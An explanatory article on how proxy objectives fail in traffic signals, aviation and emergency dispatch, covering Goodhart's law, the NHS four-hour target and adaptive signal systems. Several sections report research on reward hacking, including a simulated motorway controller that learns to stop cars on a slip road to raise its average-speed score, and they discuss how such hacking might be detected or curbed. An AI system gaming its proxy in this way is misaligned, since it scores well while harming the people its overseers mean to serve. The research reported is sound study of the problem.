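# Proxy Objectives in Automated Allocation for Traffic Control, Aviation and Emergency Medicine

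## Proxy objectives and automated allocation

Automated allocation is the use of software to share out a scarce resource. Traffic signals divide green time among the cars at a junction, arrival-planning tools assign landing slots, and dispatch software assigns ambulances. An *allocation system* decides who gets the resource now and who waits. It can be the software alone or the software together with the staff and rules around it.

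Every such system has an *objective*, the quantity that its designers or managers set it to maximise or minimise. A signal controller, for example, might minimise the total delay of all vehicles. Most systems also have *constraints*, limits that the system may not cross however much the objective would improve, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft on approach. When an objective includes several things, the system will give up some of one for enough of another. It can sacrifice anything left out of both the objective and the constraints without worsening the objective or breaching a constraint.

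The *true objective* of the people who run roads, airports and ambulance services is to reduce deaths and injuries. Their systems usually optimise a *proxy objective*, a measurable substitute such as delay, fuel use, response time or throughput (the number of vehicles, aircraft or patients handled in a given time). Reducing delay is also a goal in itself, because drivers value short journeys, but delay becomes a proxy for safety when a controller optimises only delay.

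Proxies differ in how they relate to the thing they replace. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth focuses on proxies that count only some of what matters, as a step counter does for health. Other proxies count the right things but weigh them wrongly, or count something that nobody cares about in itself but that tends to correlate with what they do care about.

### Why designers use proxies

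Deaths are a poor feedback signal for automated systems because they are rare, reach the data late and have many causes. Suppose a junction has one fatal crash every ten years on average, and a new signal plan halves the risk. If crashes happen independently of one another, the chance of a decade without a fatal crash rises from 37% to 61%. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence that the new plan is safer. A controller that adjusts its timings every few seconds also needs much faster feedback, which detectors in the road can provide by registering each queue as it forms.

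Hospitals have the same gap between fast and slow data. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes English emergency departments where computers track every patient's wait in real time, on screens that may change colour when a patient passes three hours. To find out which patients had died within 30 days, the economists needed separate official mortality statistics. A death record also does not show how much the wait contributed, since a stroke patient, for example, may die even after prompt treatment.

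In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists cost, availability and speed of feedback among the properties that make a measure practical, and warns that these properties tempt people to measure what is easy. When the outcome arrives too late to use, designers measure intermediate results instead, and it may not be known how closely those results track the final goal.

### One ambulance, two patients

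An automated system that optimizes a sensible-looking proxy can pick the wrong patient. For example, one ambulance is free, and it is 4 minutes from a person with a sprained ankle and 9 minutes from a person in cardiac arrest. The two patients are 9 minutes apart, and each needs 30 minutes on scene.

If the crew goes first to the nearest patient, who has an ankle injury, it arrives after 4 minutes, leaves at minute 34 and reaches the patient in cardiac arrest at minute 43. If it goes to the patient in cardiac arrest first, it arrives after 9 minutes, leaves at minute 39 and reaches the patient with the ankle injury at minute 48.

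| Order | Ankle patient waits | Arrest patient waits | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 4 min | 43 min | 23.5 min |
| Arrest first | 48 min | 9 min | 28.5 min |

A system that minimises the mean wait sends the crew to the patient with the ankle injury first and leaves the patient in cardiac arrest waiting 43 minutes, which is almost certainly fatal without other help. The software is working correctly, because going to the cardiac arrest first would make both arrivals five minutes later and so raise the mean by five minutes. The mean gives both patients' waits equal weight, however urgent their conditions.

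One repair is to count each minute of the arrest patient's wait *w* times as much as a minute of the other patient's. Nearest first then gives a weighted total of 4 + 43*w* minutes and arrest first gives 48 + 9*w*, so arrest first is better when *w* exceeds 44/34, or about 1.3. Anyone who thinks a minute in cardiac arrest is at least a third worse than a minute with a sprained ankle should therefore send the crew to the arrest first. Forbidding any plan that leaves an arrest waiting more than ten minutes would also work here, but it would rule out every plan if the arrest were eleven minutes away. Both repairs assume that the control room knows which patient is in cardiac arrest.

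Switching to another simple measure does not necessarily help. One such measure is the share of calls reached within eight minutes, the form of target that Britain gave its ambulance services. On this measure, nearest first scores one out of two and arrest first scores zero.

### Five ways a proxy fails

The ambulance example turns on a missing variable, clinical urgency, which is how much a patient loses by waiting. Proxies in traffic, aviation and medicine fail in other ways as well:

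1. The objective omits something that matters for safety.
2. A threshold treats unlike cases as alike, so that a wait of four hours and one minute counts the same as a wait of twelve hours.
3. Some people or places produce more records than others, and help follows the records.
4. The record reflects past treatment and not need, so that a sick person whom doctors never saw looks healthy.
5. People change their behaviour or their records to score well.

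Unevenly recorded data and records of past treatment both cause problems before optimisation begins. More data of the same kind will not fix these problems, because the new records will have the same gap.

Omission, thresholds and gaming have a long history in management by target. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe all three in the English health service of the early 2000s, where ministers set numerical targets, published the results and put managers who missed them at risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood argue that such a regime treats part of performance as representative of the whole. A threshold also gives units below it a reason to improve and units above it a reason to let their performance fall to the required level. Their example of gaming comes from the 2005 election campaign, when a voter confronted Tony Blair, then prime minister, over a target for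 family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. The voter complained that in many places patients could no longer book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

The harder problem in their account is that the centre cannot tell from the reported figures alone whether they reflect real success. Figures that meet the target may also result from neglecting whatever nobody measures, from staff hitting the number in a way that defeats its purpose, or from false data.

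### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the way a measure becomes less reliable with use, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed, as "Goodhart's law", that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In a recollection that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. Most people now know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave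 in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's sentence is catchier than the original, but it claims more than the evidence supports. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan covers, which are not equally serious.

The mildest problem with a proxy is statistical. Suppose a triage score equals a patient's true urgency plus random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. If a caller scores two points above average, their expected urgency is only one point above average, because a high score is partly luck. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it does little harm in a dispatch queue, since the caller with the highest score still has the highest expected urgency.

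Another mechanism is that a relationship that held over the ordinary range may fail outside it. Somewhat shorter visits might free crews for the next call, but very short ones would leave patients half treated. Intervention can also break the link between measure and goal. If a manager stops the waiting-time clock earlier in the visit, only the recorded waiting times improve. In the last mechanism, other people with their own aims adapt to the measure once they know about it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, apply this mechanism to prediction models, where people who know how a model scores them go to some trouble or expense to alter the information it receives.

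### When a proxy helps

The four-hour target in English emergency departments is the best-documented case of a proxy that does a great deal of good while distorting behaviour. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in 2010. Managers who repeatedly missed the target could lose their jobs, and in 2011/12 a hospital below the standard paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, compared with an average income of $140 per patient.

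The policy covered the whole country at once, so Gruber and colleagues had no unaffected hospitals for comparison and used the distribution of waiting times instead. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, reports that more than a tenth of patients left the department in the last ten minutes before the limit. Gruber and colleagues estimated how waits would have been distributed without that spike, then compared treatment and deaths under the two distributions.

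The target cut waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. It also distorted medical decisions, raising admissions by about 12%. Many of the extra patients received little treatment on the ward, which suggests that staff admitted them to meet the target. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, and the 2023 journal version reports the same result. The risk of death over a full year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which IFS estimates meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012-13.

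Faster care seems to explain the gain better than the extra admissions do. Deaths fell most among patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where hours matter, and did not fall among patients with several cancers. The estimate depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried out before the limit resembled the others. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups' recorded traits and found little difference, though doctors may notice things that the records don't contain.

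The point at which optimising a measure stops helping matters more than whether the measure is a proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that designers need to test a proxy under the optimisation pressure it will face in use. Neth and others use formal methods to look for the conditions under which optimising a proxy further lowers the true objective.

According to IFS, the target worked well for patients, at least while hospitals were broadly meeting it. They no longer do. The share of patients within four hours had fallen to 79.8% by December 2019, and the government asked for only 78% for 2025/26. A 95% target allows only one patient in twenty to exceed four hours, so a hospital can hardly meet it on easy cases alone. A 78% target allows more than one in five to do so, and once a patient has passed four hours, the target provides no further incentive to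 hurry.

Recent figures fit that worry. *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports findings by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that performance against the four-hour target has gradually improved in recent years, while the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more has tripled since Covid. Adrian Boyle, then president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, complained in The Independent that policy favoured "cut fingers and sprained ankles" over the older patients most likely to die.

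It is less clear whether the target causes the long waits. The Hackney Citizen's *A target that rewards the least sick* reports that Homerton Hospital in London dealt with 81.7% of patients within four hours in 2025/26 but left 972 people waiting more than 12 hours for a bed. The hospital's board mainly blamed rising demand and a shortage of free beds. One bed in six held a patient who was well enough to leave but had nowhere to go. A target that ignores long waits would let them happen without having caused them. In March 2026 NHS England, which runs the health service, offered hospitals a share of £80 million if they both dealt with 90% of patients within four hours and kept 12-hour waits below 5%, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) (2026).

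### Software, staff and organisations

Ministers imposed the four-hour target on hospitals, and people did most of the optimising. A national target influences a whole organisation, in which thousands of people each find their own way of meeting it. Other allocation systems leave much less to people. A signal controller changes the lights without anyone reviewing each change. Dispatch or triage software often advises staff, who can reject a recommendation if they notice the problem and have the time and authority to act.

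The same proxy can therefore go wrong differently in each setting. A dispatcher who hears "not breathing" can overrule a screen that prioritises the ankle injury, but an unattended system will apply the objective as written every time. Staff under a target can protect patients from a bad measure or falsify the record, and evidence of either response is little help in predicting how a traffic controller will behave. The settings also overlap, as in the hospitals where a ministerial target changed the colour of a doctor's screen.

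An automated system's proxy objective can fail without any intent to cheat. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that selection or reward based on an imperfect measure creates pressure away from the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. They add that other forces may hold this pressure in check and that the failure is often only partial. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a learning system scores well on its proxy objective but does badly on the true one.

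## A simulated motorway merge where the controller blocks cars

A simulation of cars joining a motorway from a slip road provides a clear example of reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a program to keep average speed high, as a proxy for short journeys. Larger versions of the program did this by stopping cars on the slip road and leaving them there.

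The controller is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries actions, receives a score called a *reward*, and adjusts itself to score higher. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every situation. Pan and colleagues ran the agent in Flow, a tool built on the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and brakes when it gets too close to the one in front. The agent drives the others, and it receives the position and speed of each car it drives and of the cars immediately ahead and behind. It controls only the acceleration of its own cars and has no signals or barriers, so it can hold traffic back only by slowing or stopping those cars.

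The true reward favoured a short average journey time and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced journey time with average speed. Both measure how well traffic flows, so the experiment does not test road safety.

With small neural networks, the agent learned to merge its cars, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. With larger networks, it learned to stop its cars before they merged. The motorway cars, which far outnumbered them, no longer had to slow down to let them in, so the average speed went up. The average journey became much longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

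### Why a stopped car raises the average

Suppose there are ten cars, one of them on the slip road. If it merges, all ten travel at an average of 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine continue at 30, and the average across all ten is 270 divided by 10, or 27. Blocking the car therefore raises the average speed by 2 metres per second, even though that car never arrives.

Comparing average journey times reverses the result. Over three kilometres, every car takes 120 seconds when the cars merge. When the controller blocks one car, the other nine finish in 100 seconds, but the average for all ten exceeds 120 seconds once the blocked car has been on the road for more than five minutes, and it keeps rising while that car is stuck.

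The two measures diverge because a stationary car's travel time keeps growing while its speed stays at zero. In this example, the car lowers the average speed by 3 metres per second whether it has waited a minute or an hour.

Blocking does not always score higher on the proxy. If merging slowed the traffic only to 28 metres per second, it would score 28, compared with 27 for blocking. An engineer who tested this controller on a quiet road could see it merge every time and conclude that average speed was a good objective. A real signal controller could produce the same result as the blocked ramp by holding a small side road at red.

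### Sudden changes with model size

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. A larger network can represent more policies, including more ways to exploit a flaw in the reward. In the merge task, the proxy reward rose with network size while the true reward fell, dropping sharply at the point where the agent switched from merging to blocking. They call such a switch a *phase transition*.

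Network size is only a rough measure of an agent's ability, so another test kept the network the same and changed how finely the agent could set its acceleration. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of large networks.

The merge was one of nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested in four simulated settings: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine led to reward hacking, and in four of those five the change of behaviour was sudden. Traffic accounted for three of the five. The traffic proxies were wrong in different ways:

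| Flaw in the traffic proxy | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weights | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Wrong measure of the right idea | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Too narrow an area | Yes, suddenly |

Across all four settings, one of the four proxies with wrong weights did harm, as did three of the four with a wrong measure. Choosing the wrong quantity may therefore be worse than weighting the right ones badly, but there are far too few cases to settle it. Overall, five of the nine proxies did harm, but that is not an estimate of how often deployed systems fail, because Pan and colleagues picked the proxies by hand and built each one to be faulty.

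The sudden switch is the more worrying result for anyone who has to approve such a system, because a trend drawn through the small models would give little warning of what a larger one does. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small model that people had checked. They scored three detectors by how often each rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the merge with the average-speed proxy, the detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. They did better on some of the other tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one task.

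### When the proxy leaves something out

Average speed at least reflects a stopped car, but other proxies omit something altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what optimising such a proxy does to the part it omits. The paper assumes that people value several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. It also assumes that each attribute has a minimum and that resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.

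If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and score higher, so optimisation would not have finished.

A small example shows the path to that end point. A junction has 10 units of green time to split between a main road, which gets *a*, and a side road, which gets *b*. The true value is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit given to a road adds less than the one before. The proxy is √*a* because only the main road has detectors.

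| *a* (main road) | *b* (side road) | Proxy, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The main road starts with too little green time, so raising the proxy helps at first. The true value peaks at an even split, returns to its starting level when *a* reaches 8, and ends a quarter below that level. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show where to stop.

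Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily bad. If hardly anyone used the side road, zero green time might be close to the right amount. The loss in the example is also limited, because green time can't go below zero. Their stronger theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, the omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and no gain elsewhere can be large enough to make up for it.

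A constraint guaranteeing the side road 3 units would limit the damage by stopping the optimiser at *a* = 7, where the true value is 4.38. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse another remedy, in which a person revises the proxy at intervals according to what is running short. At the junction, that would mean adding the side road to the objective once the main road had enough. Both remedies depend on someone noticing the side road, which the proxy left out because nobody was measuring it.

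### Defining reward hacking

These examples don't show how good a proxy must be before it is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a very strict standard. It defines a proxy as *hackable* if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Average speed on the merge fails this standard because it ranks blocking above merging, while journey time, the true reward, ranks them the other way round.

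Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen passes the test, because it never gives a higher score to the less valuable of two sets of rooms. A reward that counts only the attic fails, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and none for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

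Even the proxy that passes will fail if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. When the system chooses from a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies always exist. This is an argument for giving a controller a short list of plans, although someone still has to find an unhackable proxy for that list.

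Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever encounter them. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on how people choose one. A traffic engineer picks average speed because high speeds and short journey times go together on roads with ordinary drivers. The paper defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates with the true reward in the situations produced by a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the reference policy.

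This definition explains the merge well. Human drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road, so the correlation between speed and journey time comes from data with almost no such cases. Optimisation produces those cases, and the correlation no longer holds in them.

The correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data. Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy that imitates human driving and found a clear positive correlation on the merge. Pan and colleagues had earlier compared total rewards over whole runs of their own agent, early in training and at its highest proxy score, and the merge was the only task where they found a negative correlation. They also found reward hacking on tasks with a strongly positive correlation, so a high correlation in past data is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

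### Staying close to ordinary driving

If the proxy works for ordinary driving and fails far from it, an obvious remedy is to keep the optimised policy near ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. They measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. With *r* for the correlation between the two rewards, and *D* for the distance between the new policy and the reference policy:

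true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*) / *r*

*D* is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the new policy and the reference policy produce the same situations and actions at the same frequencies, and it grows steeply when the new policy produces situations and actions that are very rare under the reference policy.

If the correlation is 0.8, the square root is 0.6. With a proxy gain of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8, or 0.125. If *D* is 1, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. This proxy gain is therefore trustworthy only if the system achieved it through small changes rather than strange ones.

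In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance. The median true rewards on the merge over five training runs were as follows, where less negative is better.

| Controller | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, imitating human drivers | −2,280 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57,380 |
| Trained on average speed with the best distance penalty | −1,150 |
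| Trained directly on the true reward | −930 |

Training on average speed alone made the traffic about 25 times worse than ordinary driving by this score. With the penalty, training on average speed achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, so speed was a useful objective as long as the agent could not stray far.

Two features of the experiment make the remedy look better than it would in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur without a penalty, so −57,380 shows what can go wrong and is not a typical result. They also report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify.

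The true reward depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. At a quarter of the best value, it was −54,350, almost as bad as with no penalty. At half the best value, the median was a respectable −1,350, but results varied enormously between training runs. Too strong a penalty did much less harm. Even five times the best value gave −1,850, well above the reference policy. On this task, at least, a stronger penalty is the safer choice when the designer is unsure.

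### Training against the worst case

The distance penalty still relies on one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown and consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy they find the reward function that gives it the lowest score, then choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. This *max-min* method is also equivalent to a kind of distance penalty, but its formula differs from that of Laidlaw and colleagues.

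On the merge, the max-min policy had a worst-case score of −268, compared with about −19,600 for the policy trained by the earlier method. Liu and colleagues trained the max-min policy for this worst case, so it should have some advantage here. They also tested the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Over a wide range of these levels, the max-min policy had the highest average score and the least variation.

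On the true reward, the order was reversed. The reference policy scored −1,004, the max-min policy −750 and the earlier method −666, on a different scale from the table above. The max-min method therefore gave up about a quarter of the earlier method's gain over the reference policy to protect against a true reward that might have been quite different. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the designers know about what they have left out.

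The max-min method needs an assumed value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy beat the reference on the true reward at 0.3 and 0.4, but did worse than the reference at 0.1, 0.2 and every value from 0.5 to 0.8, which is what the method is meant to prevent. Their rule was to take the value with the best worst-case score, which was 0.3. It is encouraging that the rule found this value without using the true reward, though the result comes from a single simulated road.

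Both methods also need a decent reference policy. The merge has one, because human drivers already get cars off slip roads tolerably well. If the reference policy had a serious fault, the new system would reproduce some of it, because the penalty discourages any large change, including a large improvement. For example, if an ambulance service used its past dispatch decisions as the reference, and those decisions had always left one district waiting, a system that stayed close to them would tend to leave it waiting too.

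## Traffic signals and route guidance that minimise delay

Adaptive traffic signals have controlled real junctions for decades. Most stay close to ordinary timings because they adjust an existing plan by a few seconds at a time. A signal plan has three main settings. The *cycle length* is how long the lights take to serve every direction once. The *green split* divides the cycle among the directions. The *offset* is the time between green starting at one junction and at the next, and a good offset lets a group of cars reach successive junctions on green. An adaptive system continually adjusts these settings to the traffic its detectors register, usually through wire loops under the road surface.

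### What SCOOT and SCATS optimise

Two of the best-known systems are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney. *Vendors' Descriptions of Major Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, a collection from around 2009, describes both. SCOOT's detectors sit well before the stop line, ideally at least seven seconds' drive away, so that a traffic model can predict the queue before it forms. The software estimates how small timing changes would affect an index of vehicle delays and stops. It can move the split by one or four seconds at each change of the lights. It reconsiders the offset once a cycle and the cycle length every few minutes.

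SCATS usually detects vehicles at the stop line and sets signal timings from the *degree of saturation*, the share of the available green time that traffic uses. It adjusts the splits so that competing approaches are equally saturated, and the cycle length so that the busiest lane stays near a chosen saturation, typically 90%. A side road that fills 90% of a short green therefore counts the same as a main road that fills 90% of a long one, although drivers on the side road wait through a much longer red.

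Some systems openly favour the main road. ACS Lite, an American system in the same collection, also balances saturation, and it cut delay by 35% in a trial in Houston. When a side road has more traffic than any reasonable split could clear, however, the software protects the engineer's original timings and will not shorten the main road's original green if that would push the main road above 90% saturation. The vendor found such overloads most predictable at shopping centre exits in late November and December, so drivers leaving then may wait through several cycles by design.

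SCOOT's index covers vehicles but not pedestrians. Transport for London (TfL), which runs London's traffic signals, wanted SCOOT to time each pedestrian stage according to measured demand. This required changes to the core of the software, according to *Pedestrian SCOOT System* by TRL, a British transport research company. The usual calculation also leaves out emergency vehicles, but they get an override. In SCATS, for example, an operator can give an ambulance green lights along its route.

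### A longer cycle and a longer wait at the kerb

Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use a main road and 100 use a side road. Twenty people an hour cross the main road on foot during the side road's 30 seconds of green. The engineer can choose a 60-second cycle or a 120-second cycle that gives the extra minute to the main road.

If vehicles arrive evenly, a red light of *r* seconds costs the drivers on an approach a total of *qr*² / 2(1 − *q*/*s*) seconds. Here *q* is the number of vehicles arriving per second and *s* is the number per second that can leave on green, say 1 for the main road and 0.5 for the side road. Pedestrians can step off in the first seven seconds of the side road's green. Ignoring the yellow lights, the average waits are:

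| Road user | 60-second cycle | 120-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on the main road | 11 s | 6 s |
| Driver on the side road | 8 s | 36 s |
| All drivers | 11 s | 8 s |
| Pedestrian | 23 s | 53 s |

A controller that minimises total vehicle delay picks the longer cycle, which saves the average driver three seconds. The average pedestrian then waits half a minute longer, and an unlucky one waits 113 seconds.

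Including pedestrians' delay in the total would still favour the longer cycle, because drivers together save about 3,970 seconds an hour while the 20 pedestrians together lose about 600. The shorter cycle would be better only if a second of a pedestrian's wait counted nearly seven times as much as a driver's, or if more than 130 pedestrians crossed each hour. A limit on how long anyone may wait would protect pedestrians however few they were.

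Long waits affect safety because some pedestrians give up and cross against the signal. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference for traffic engineers, warns that this becomes more likely after about 30 seconds, when pedestrians grow impatient. In the example, the average wait exceeds 30 seconds only with the longer cycle. The number of resulting crashes is harder to estimate, because people also cross on red when the road is clear, which is less dangerous. Pedestrians who give up and cross are also no longer included in any count of people waiting.

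Newer systems are designed to account for all road users. London is moving to a system called FUSION. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, contrasts it with SCOOT's focus on vehicle delay and stops. TfL describes the change as a world first that will let it optimise green time for pedestrians, bicycles, buses and cars. In the United States, *Traffic Signal Timing & Operations Strategies*, from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), refers engineers to a newer timing manual with a similar aim.

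Somebody still has to decide how much each person's time is worth. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) gives the example of a school junction at 8:30 in the morning, where the system must choose among a line of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children on foot. TfL's announced target for an upgraded FUSION is still mostly about speed. According to Traffic Technology Today, TfL expects up to 14% less delay and £1 billion in benefits from shorter journeys.

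### Green Light and the Beijing pilots

Minimising stops instead of delay can make pedestrians wait longer at the kerb. OPAC, another American system in the vendors' collection, lets engineers choose how much weight to give each. Emphasising delay generally leads to shorter signal cycles, while emphasising stops tends to lead to longer ones.

Google Research's *Green Light* describes software that infers a junction's existing signal timings and traffic patterns from Google Maps driving data, then recommends changes such as a few more seconds of green. City engineers accept or reject each one. Google measures how many stops an accepted change has prevented and estimates the effect on emissions, since half of the emissions at a junction come from vehicles accelerating after a stop. The emissions model treats all traffic as a single type of vehicle.

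Google reports up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions with Green Light. These are best-case figures, and those for stops come from the company's own analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023, according to a footnote in Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*. The service covered 114 junctions in Boston by May 2025 (Google, 2025). By the summer of 2026, about 20 cities were taking part and Vancouver was joining them, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

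Google says the new plans improve traffic flow for all road users, including people who don't use its products. That may be true of drivers, because the data include their stops. But if a recommendation lengthened the cycle, pedestrians' extra wait at the kerb would not appear in either headline figure. The engineer who approves the change is the main protection for pedestrians.

Beijing has gone further in 2026, with systems that respond to traffic during the day. In Haidian district, a large AI model analyses flow, queues and congestion and can produce about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *AI Traffic Lights Go Live at 19 Beijing Junctions* (2026). In Chaoyang district, software combines navigation data with roadside video and checks the network every 15 to 20 minutes, according to Beijing Daily's *"AI Traffic Police" at 62 Junctions in Chaoyang* (2026).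 The newest system, from the navigation company Amap, needs no new roadside equipment and uses navigation users' movements to recommend timings to the traffic police, according to Beijing Daily's *"Cloud-Controlled Traffic Lights" at Nearly 100 Junctions* (2026).

| Pilot | Junctions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, June | 19, with results for 13 | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% |
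| Chaoyang, August | 62 | Delay at main junctions down at least 15% on average, stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Amap, November | Nearly 100 | Stopped time down 19.4%, traffic efficiency up 19% |

All of these results are for vehicles. An official in Haidian told the newspaper that the model there also represents pedestrians, but that does not mean it shortens their wait. Amap's system becomes more accurate as more people navigate with it, so it will have the least data on people who walk, cycle or drive familiar routes without the app.

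The new signals have also been linked to a good crash record without much reason. Beijing News Radio's *AI Model Manages Beijing's Traffic Lights, No Deaths at Key Junctions* (2026) makes the link only in its headline. The text reports no deaths at 100 key junctions in the first half of the year, along with 95% helmet use among riders of bicycles and similar vehicles, but does not credit the AI. The model was running at 13 junctions in its first area. Beijing Daily's *Beijing's Traffic Lights Use a Large AI Model* (2026) reports a 30% fall in crashes at a junction elsewhere in the city, but that fall was due to the district widening the cycle lanes and removing a contraflow lane.

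### Controllers that learn their own timings

Researchers have also trained reinforcement-learning agents, the kind of program used in the merge experiment, to run signals in simulation. Common rewards penalise queue length, waiting time or *pressure*, which is the number of vehicles on the road into a junction minus the number on the road out. Eight cars waiting to enter an empty road (a pressure of 8) therefore go before 12 cars waiting to enter a road that already holds 10 (a pressure of 2). This avoids sending traffic into a full road, but a single car on a side road can never create a pressure above 1, however long it waits.

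Queue length and waiting time are closely related, because adding up the number of queuing cars every second gives the total time cars spend queuing. Under both rewards, a two-minute wait for one driver therefore counts the same as a one-second wait for each of 120 drivers.

The controller's planning horizon can matter more than the choice between them. In the earlier example, each 30-second red delays drivers on the main road by 225 seconds in total. Suppose one car is waiting on the side road and letting it out requires such a red. A controller that looks two minutes ahead compares 225 seconds of delay with at most 120 seconds of waiting, so it keeps the car waiting. Two minutes later, the same comparison gives the same result. A longer horizon would let the car out, as would a rule that caps every wait.

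### Do adaptive signals reduce crashes?

The evidence from real junctions is more encouraging than these examples might suggest. A delay-minimising signal could plausibly reduce crashes, because cars that stop less often are less likely to be hit from behind. The effect is difficult to measure because cities often improve junctions after a year with unusually many crashes, and crashes tend to fall the next year even without improvements.

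Analysts usually estimate how many crashes a junction would have had without new signals by using *empirical Bayes*, a method that combines the junction's own record with the average for similar junctions. Suppose a junction had 10 crashes in the year before the new signals, similar junctions average 6, and the two figures get equal weight. The expected number is then 8. If the junction has 7 crashes in the year after, the estimated reduction is 12.5%, compared with 30% from a simple before-and-after comparison. Engineers call the ratio of actual to expected crashes, here 0.875, a *crash modification factor*.

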